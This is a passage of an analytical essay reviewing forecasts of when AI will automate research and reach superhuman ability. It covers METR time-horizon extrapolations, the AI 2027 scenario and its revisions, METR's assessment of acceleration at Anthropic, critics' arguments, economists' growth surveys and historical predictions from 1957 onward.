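Forecasts also depend on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is almost 11 times as long, a difference of 3.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, a forecaster who requires 80% reliability will get a date about 14 months later than one who accepts 50%. Extending the same curve to a 99% success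 rate would give a horizon of about seven seconds, though METR has too few results to estimate it with any confidence.

### From a time horizon to a date

If the horizon is now *h*, the target is *H* and each doubling takes *d* months, the wait in months is

*T* = *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

In May 2026 the best published horizon at 80% reliability was about 3.1 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, would require growth by a factor of 645, or 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take 37 months, until mid-2029. Reaching 6,000 hours, or three years of work, would require 10.9 doublings. At five and a half months per doubling, that would take 60 months, until May 2031.

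| Target | 4 months per doubling | 5.5 months per doubling | 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (one month) | April 2028 | December 2028 | September 2029 |
| 2,000 hours (one year) | June 2029 | August 2030 | October 2031 |
| 6,000 hours (three years) | December 2029 | May 2031 | September 2032 |

Many forecasters expect the doublings to get faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the usual reason. An AI that can finish a project of several weeks must already be able to plan and correct its own mistakes, so a project of several months should not be much harder. AI could also speed up the research that produces the next AI.

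Suppose that the first doubling of task length takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. AI then reaches 2,000-hour tasks in 25 months instead of 37, in June 2028, and 6,000-hour tasks only two months after that. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total, so in this model AI can do tasks of any length by September 2029. A small assumption about the shape of the curve brings the 2,000-hour date forward by a year, and the past data are too noisy to confirm or rule out that assumption.

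Forecasters have to choose the target time horizon by judgement, because nobody has seen an AI that can replace researchers. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, which has vaguer goals and often depends on other people. An AI might manage year-long tasks of the kind METR sets and still be poor at running a research project, or it might become good enough at research with a much shorter horizon. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that people had misread METR's trend as a forecast of AGI within five years, and that the trend provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

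### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, directed by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has published the most detailed forecasts based on this kind of extrapolation. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027, then speeds up AI research until superintelligence emerges around the end of that year. Manuel, who shared the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes its writers as saying they based it on trends, war games, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and their earlier forecasting successes.

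AI 2027 presents its scenario as a best guess. The forecasters chose 2027 because it seemed to be roughly the most likely single year, not because it was their median. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the most likely year comes before the median.

In December 2025 the group published the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Its dates were later than the scenario's. The main milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

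The forecast dates moved earlier again within months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, gives several reasons. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland his to four and a half, because METR's new trend was faster and the latest models kept up with it. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, this change in his opinion of what the job requires brings the date forward by about six months on its own.

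| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The group has also graded *AI 2027* against events. By April it thought the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the automated coders arrive in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, they would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. In August the group raised the figure to 70–90%, which gives a date between May 2027 and January 2028. This is a good result for such a specific scenario, but the people who wrote it also decided how to grade it. The grading also covers only the early part of the story, before AI does most of the research.

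### Measuring the speed-up directly

By August 2026 the group had become dissatisfied with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

They assume that uplift minus one, the part due to AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, and that the part due to AI doubled every five months. That part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. His overall median was earlier, and he expects uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially.

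The choice of target affects the forecast date less here than it does in forecasts based on time horizons. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, as the full model does, would delay the date by less than four months. The present uplift is harder to estimate. If AI made engineers only 1.2 times as fast in August 2026, the same calculation would move the date back a year, to May 2029.

Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same people set the assumptions for each method and already had dates in mind. They still disagreed a lot about timing. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070.

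### METR's report on Anthropic

The evidence that changed their minds came from Anthropic, where METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on tests, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work but provided free use of its models.

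METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

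METR was confident that the current acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. People still ran the research, mostly using AI as an assistant. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

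### The forecast of November 2026

Five days after METR's report came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to make a forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. That is roughly the result if progress is 1.9 times as fast overall and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). They estimate that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

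Speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computers to run experiments, and more productive employees do not increase the number of computers. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that progress would speed up this much by November.

In the new forecast, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when there will be a superhuman AI researcher. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

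| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does with each degree of independence | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can keep accelerating AI | Some time in 2027 |
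| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its assumptions. The two dates for the capability index depend on whether AI was already doing much of the work a year earlier. Most of the simple methods leave out the acceleration that would come from automating more research, so their dates could be too late.

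The last method uses the AI Futures Model, which runs many simulations with different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues discarded the simulations that did not show AI speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Half of those that remained produced a superhuman researcher by February 2027. This date moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, because that excluded many simulations with unusually rapid growth. The model gave the observed result less than a 4% chance, so it was probably wrong in some way, and the simulations that match may share its mistakes. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and had some candidates, but reached no strong conclusions.

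All of the project's forecasters who took part in the update now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would allow it to automate all white-collar work. OpenAI's stated plans are less ambitious than the 2027 forecast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have by March 2028 an AI researcher that can advance deep learning.

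These forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. Lifland and colleagues want companies to slow it, because they think nobody yet knows how to make such an AI safe. If companies did slow down and no superhuman researcher appeared in 2027, the forecast would not have failed, but it would be hard to tell whether it had been right.

In the earlier example of successive ageing treatments, if very capable AI arrived at the end of 2027 instead of 2030, the third treatment would move only from 2052 to 2050.

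### What outsiders cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version. METR accepts that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. It also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

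Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping.

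His argument is reasonable, but it does not help anyone test the forecast. According to Mother Jones, one sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Some critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

The published numbers are also consistent with a much smaller acceleration. METR's estimate from Anthropic's index ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster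 by comparison.

If the true acceleration were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of it, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of only 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The project's large revision therefore depends on METR's central estimate being about right.

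The estimate may also be too low. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, points out that most of the acceleration is visible only in models Anthropic has not released. The estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the newest of these models. METR thinks it may have underestimated the acceleration if AI is about to automate more of the research.

### How much faster staff really work

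In October, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. This was double their estimate for a different model a few months earlier. METR considered the figure very weak evidence. It came from quick, informal Slack polls, and a company does not progress 12 times as fast just because each employee does some tasks faster.

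People have several reasons to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) distinguished speed (how much faster someone finishes a task) from value (how much more their work is worth). Employees with AI take on extra tasks that they would not have bothered with before. AI greatly speeds up these tasks, but they may not be worth much.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim in its title literally, which makes it easier to judge. A fourfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all its AI tools in exchange for every technical employee being able to do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood thinks a speed-up this large is very unlikely, but would greatly shorten its AI timelines if it turned out to be real.

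Experiments have measured much smaller gains. A METR study of software developers found that AI made them between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR (2026) regards this as a probable lower bound, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part or to submit tasks they might have to do without it.

Anthropic's output of code suggests a figure in between. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. METR (2026) used standard economic models to estimate how much this raises research output. In one model, if coding makes up half of a researcher's job, total output rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times the output. All the models METR tried gave more than 2. But they assume that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI writes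 twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output in the square-root model only doubles.

The project relies more on METR's measurement of how fast the models are improving than on the employees' reports, so its 2027 forecast does not depend entirely on whether those reports are accurate. In its November update, the method that depends most directly on the reports gives the latest date, mid-2028. If the reports are too high, that date should probably be later still.

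Patel (2026), in an interview discussed below, raised another objection by asking why the growth of revenue was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

The question matters because the project used revenue as one of its three methods in August. One possible answer is that companies earn nothing from unreleased models, where the acceleration is clearest.

### Lower odds, and Christiano's forecast

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts METR's findings but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. In his newsletter, he argues that past observations are noisy and that small differences in how quickly an exponential trend accelerates lead to very different dates. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also thinks many of them are correcting an old mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing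 a similar pace for months. Even so, he would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman researcher existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slowed development.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

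In an interview, Paul Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of AI taking over from humans within the year nearer to 10% than to 1%. His forecast attracted particular attention because he helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, led AI safety work at the US government's AI institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself.

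Christiano bases his forecast partly on mathematics, where he says AI produced more advances in October 2026 than the field had made in the previous decade (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He argues that the same could happen in machine learning. He accepts that machine learning is messier and that researchers often have to wait for computing power, but companies are investing far more in automating it. He expects progress to slow eventually, but sees no evidence that this will happen within four years.

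Unlike the AI Futures Project, Christiano does not derive his numbers from a model. In a lecture published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says any probability of a takeover is a subjective opinion, because no quantitative model or set of similar past events can supply one.

His forecast is close to the lower end of the project's 35–65%, but the two are not independent. Both came within days of METR's report, and the people involved belong to a small community. Mother Jones notes, for example, that Christiano is married to Cotra, who works at METR. If METR has overestimated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, many of that month's forecasts are probably too early.

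## The case that AI will take longer or change the world slowly

Many critics dispute the forecasts of superhuman AI in 2027, for different reasons. Some think present methods lack an ability that people have, so superhuman AI will come later. Others think it might come fairly soon, but that society will take decades to make use of it, or that it will raise economic growth only a little. AI's progress in 2026 disproved many of the critics' doubts about mathematics and programming. Their doubts about robots, learning on the job and economic effects have held up better, partly because many of those forecasts can't be checked for years.

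### World models and reasoning

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that a system trained mainly on text cannot learn how the physical world behaves. He thinks human-level AI needs a "world model", which would let a machine predict the results of its actions. Anyone knows that an object on a table moves when you push the table, but LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly by the next year. Text evidently contains more physical knowledge than he thought, though describing how an object moves is much easier than controlling a robot arm to catch it.

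At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that something better would replace the current kind of language model within three to five years. That period ends between 2028 and 2030, so it is too early to judge the forecast, but language models are still at the centre of the leading systems. LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that neural networks recognise patterns well but reason unreliably, especially about situations unlike their training data. He thinks they need to work alongside systems that follow explicit rules. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that in 2029 AI would manage no more than two of these five tasks:

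- explain what is going on in a film
- answer questions about a novel
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's instructions
- turn any mathematical proof written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

The mathematical task looks within reach about three years early. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI posted separate proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about computation within five hours of each other.

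Marcus could fairly reply that Lean follows exactly the kind of explicit rules he recommends. But if a neural network and a proof checker are enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis, the missing ingredient was already available, and his objection now gives little reason to expect slow progress in mathematics. It still applies to work that no program can check, and proofs are not evidence of how well AI can do physical work, such as in a kitchen.

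### Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, one of the judges in the contest over de Grey's programme, is easier to assess than most sceptics because he gives dates and scores his predictions publicly. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel. He has reviewed them every New Year since, and Brooks (2025), *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, is the seventh review. Most of the predictions give a date before which something will not happen. Some also give a date by which it will happen, and for a few he wrote "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

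| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | His date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Right about the timing |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that take passengers between any two points in their area | No earlier than 2032 | Wrong |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Right so far |

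Brooks's correct prediction is less impressive than it looks. Language models became the next big thing in 2023, but they are a form of deep learning, which Brooks expected something else to replace.

The taxi prediction missed by years. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Brooks could object that the cars still need people, since he writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026) that the key measure of such services will be how often humans have to intervene. California also barred the cars from freeways in November 2026, after several had driven into a construction closure. But the prediction was about whether the service would exist, and it does.

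The dog prediction shows a weakness in the scoring. A forecast of "no earlier than 2048" can fail only if someone builds the robot before then. If nobody ever does, Brooks still counts as right, although anyone who planned for a robot in 2048 would have been misled. His scorecard is therefore a good check on people who promise things too soon, but a poor test of whether his own dates are too early.

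Brooks's case is still strongest on physical skill. He wrote that making a robot seem like a dog "is so much harder than most people imagine" (quoted in Hiltzik 2026, *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*). In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that companies cannot teach robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people, because people rely on a sense of touch that the videos do not record. The 2026 advances in mathematics and code do not refute this argument, because neither requires a sense of touch.

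Brooks has retired the long tables. He explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) that the remaining dates are getting sparser and that many things have gone in directions nobody expected. He will continue the annual reviews and include five newer predictions that run to 2036, on topics such as humanoid robots and language models. He calls these "directional", which will probably make them harder to score.

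### Why Patel changed his mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known argument that AI cannot learn on the job. A new employee improves over months by remembering mistakes and corrections, whereas a language model mostly stays as its developers trained it. Patel called this a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Dario Amodei thought the problem was easier than it seemed, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

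Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, noted that AI companies were paying for special training environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. He argued that this was a waste of money if the models would soon learn such skills for themselves, and that if they would not, AGI was not close. He drew the same conclusion from robots. People can learn to steer existing robots by remote control with very little practice, so he thought the main thing missing was a machine that learns as people do.

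Patel also considered the reply that companies only needed to build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make machines learn. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for decades without success.

Patel gave up that last claim in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said this was most of a decade away.

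Two kinds of evidence persuaded him. The first was that AI was already doing much more of the research at the leading companies. By August, Claude "led" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The second was mathematics, which showed him how fast AI can progress when a machine can check its own results. Models could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a $1 million reward.

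The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept can be worth more than many proofs. AI companies mainly want a model that scores better, and they can get one by patiently trying combinations of known ideas.

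*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) says current models are still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot do the job of Patel's video editor. By his account, Douglas's prediction has not come true. Patel has changed his mind only about whether general learning has to come first. He now expects automated researchers with narrow skills to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and general learning to result from that progress.

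One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objects that the hard part is choosing what to measure, because a model can raise its score without becoming more capable. Patel proposes measures that he thinks are hard to cheat, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The video game is a good choice because it tests the ability he says is missing. But until models improve quickly on tests like that, the idea that faster research will supply the ability remains a guess.

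According to Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI would take another decade, then found in December that new coding agents were transforming his profession. He changed his mind about programming, but may not have changed his date for AGI.

Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI can handle are much shorter in real work than in tests. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. This comparison covers only four months. METR's finding about Anthropic covered only well-specified tasks, so Naam and METR could both be right.

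### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may become far more capable but expect it to transform society over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. They argue that each stage has its own speed limits, and that a sudden advance in methods does not remove the limits on the other two.

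They also call the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and reject forecasts of a sudden takeoff. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress to something very like AGI over the next few decades, and suggests that "normal" is the wrong word for that. If this reading is correct, he disagrees with the AI Futures Project about the date as well as the effects.

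The essay includes two testable predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* disputes both predictions, but grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the job market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

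Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is now in doubt. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) cites research from the Forecasting Research Institute as showing that AI has been better than humans at forecasting geopolitical events. Narayanan and Kapoor could still insist on a comparison with teams of trained forecasters who use simple software, but most readers would have taken their essay to make a broader claim.

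Their argument about adoption has held up better, and software is the best test so far. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Claude had written 80% of the code Anthropic merged by May 2026. Narayanan says many other companies and teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They still need human engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

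Narayanan expects AI research to go the same way. Responding to the Anthropic figures that impressed Patel, he points out that the share of work at the highest level of automation was still zero. He thinks people can hand work to AI if they understand it well enough to specify it as a task, but they must still do the work between tasks, which is essential and hard to define. He therefore predicts that even automating 100% of tasks in most cognitive jobs will not cause a sudden jump.

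Anthropic's results give him some support, since an eightfold rise in code came with only about a doubling in METR's estimate of the pace of progress. But a doubling is a large effect for a technology that has not yet automated whole projects, and his prediction about full automation cannot be proved wrong until someone achieves it. An August 2026 essay in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of essays, argues from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, though Narayanan says the agents might overcome those limitations in the near future.

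### What economists expect

Most economists expect AI to raise growth only modestly, even if it becomes better than people at most work. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average.

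Respondents estimated how likely AI in 2030 was to best match each of three scenarios. The economists gave an average probability of 39% to the slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student. They gave 47% to the moderate one, in which it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days, and 14% to the rapid one, in which it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or days. Respondents also forecast yearly growth in US GDP, first overall and then assuming rapid progress.

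| Group | Moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2030 if rapid | Growth in late 2040s | Growth in late 2040s if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

US economic growth was already about 2.4%. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect the US economy in 2050 to be 25% larger than in their overall forecast. They also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 55%, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million of the lost jobs to AI. These changes would be large, but the US economy grew this fast after the Second World War.

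*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, gives the economists' reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population and trade wars could cancel some of the gains.

The comparison with electricity may be too reassuring, because electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them, whereas very capable AI could help companies adopt it. Some economic models predict explosive growth if AI automates both production and research. Even today's models might raise productivity more than the surveyed economists expect. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI can do (19.9%) by the average productivity gain (175.1%) and labour's share of costs (57%), and gets a 20% rise in productivity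 over ten years. This is about 1.8% a year from language models alone, while the economists expect total productivity growth, from every source, of only 1.2% a year by 2030. The larger estimate assumes that companies adopt AI wherever it works, which the economists doubt.

It is too early to test the growth forecasts, because they cover five-year averages. Early evidence from the job market is consistent with a modest effect. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That is a substantial effect for this group, but they did not find it across the workforce.

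The scenario probabilities have held up less well, and the 39% given to the slow scenario now looks too high. The survey closed before most of the mathematical results of 2026, and AI that proves famous conjectures has already gone well beyond literature reviews. The slow scenario may still turn out to be right about robots and everyday office work, which it also covers.

The survey's respondents also may not be representative. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147 (about 3%) finished. They adjusted the economists' answers for experience and region, but could not correct for opinions that made people more willing to spend eight hours on the subject.

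They also found that the experts' long-run economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would exist. So if a superhuman AI researcher appeared in 2027, it would refute those who think present methods cannot produce one, but most of the disagreement about growth would remain. Modest growth would not rule out a breakthrough against ageing, because a treatment that reached a few thousand people would barely change GDP.

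## How past forecasts of human-level AI have turned out

The founders of AI research predicted human-level machines decades too early. Forecasters in the past ten years have more often underestimated progress, especially in language, programming and mathematics, though they wrongly expected robots to be able to fold laundry by now.

### Forecasts from 1957 to 1993

In a 1957 talk written with his colleague Allen Newell, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and computers would discover and prove an important new theorem. He also predicted that computers would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the list. People often date these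 predictions to 1958, when they appeared in print, but Simon (1998) confirmed the earlier year in an email.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 40 years after the talk. The theorem arguably took longer. Computers had helped mathematicians with proofs before, but no language model had settled a fairly famous open problem until May 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

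Other early forecasts were about general intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original wording of many of them for Open Philanthropy. The quotations from Moravec and Vinge appear on Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed forecasts.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines capable of any work a man can do | 1980 |
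| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | A machine far beyond any person intellectually | 1984 to 2004 |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities | Around 2010 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 |

Many people date Simon's forecast to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. The forecast is less extreme than it sounds, because Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, which has to be cheaper than people as well as better. But Simon did say that machines would be technically capable of doing these jobs too within twenty years, and they were not.

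The mathematician Good changed his forecast several times. In 1959 he guessed 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. In 1965 he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 forecast.

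Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, may never have made the most extreme forecast of the period. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. He denied saying it and later called the quotation "made up". The reporter was certainly careless, since he misspelt the name of the robot in his article and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

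Some of their contemporaries were more cautious. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that people and computers might think together for 15 years before machines could think alone, but that the 15 could be 10 or 500. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the methods of the time would not lead to human-level AI. Many AI researchers dismissed him, but Muehlhauser finds his criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

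By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be to build. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Muehlhauser mentions only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Moravec. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to estimate when it would match the brain's, as Kurzweil did later. Moravec was roughly right about the hardware, but in 2010 nobody had software with humanlike abilities.

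Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the modern idea of the Singularity, also missed his date, which was 2023. But if a superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, his forecast will have been off by only four years, 34 years after he made it.

### What researchers thought in 1972

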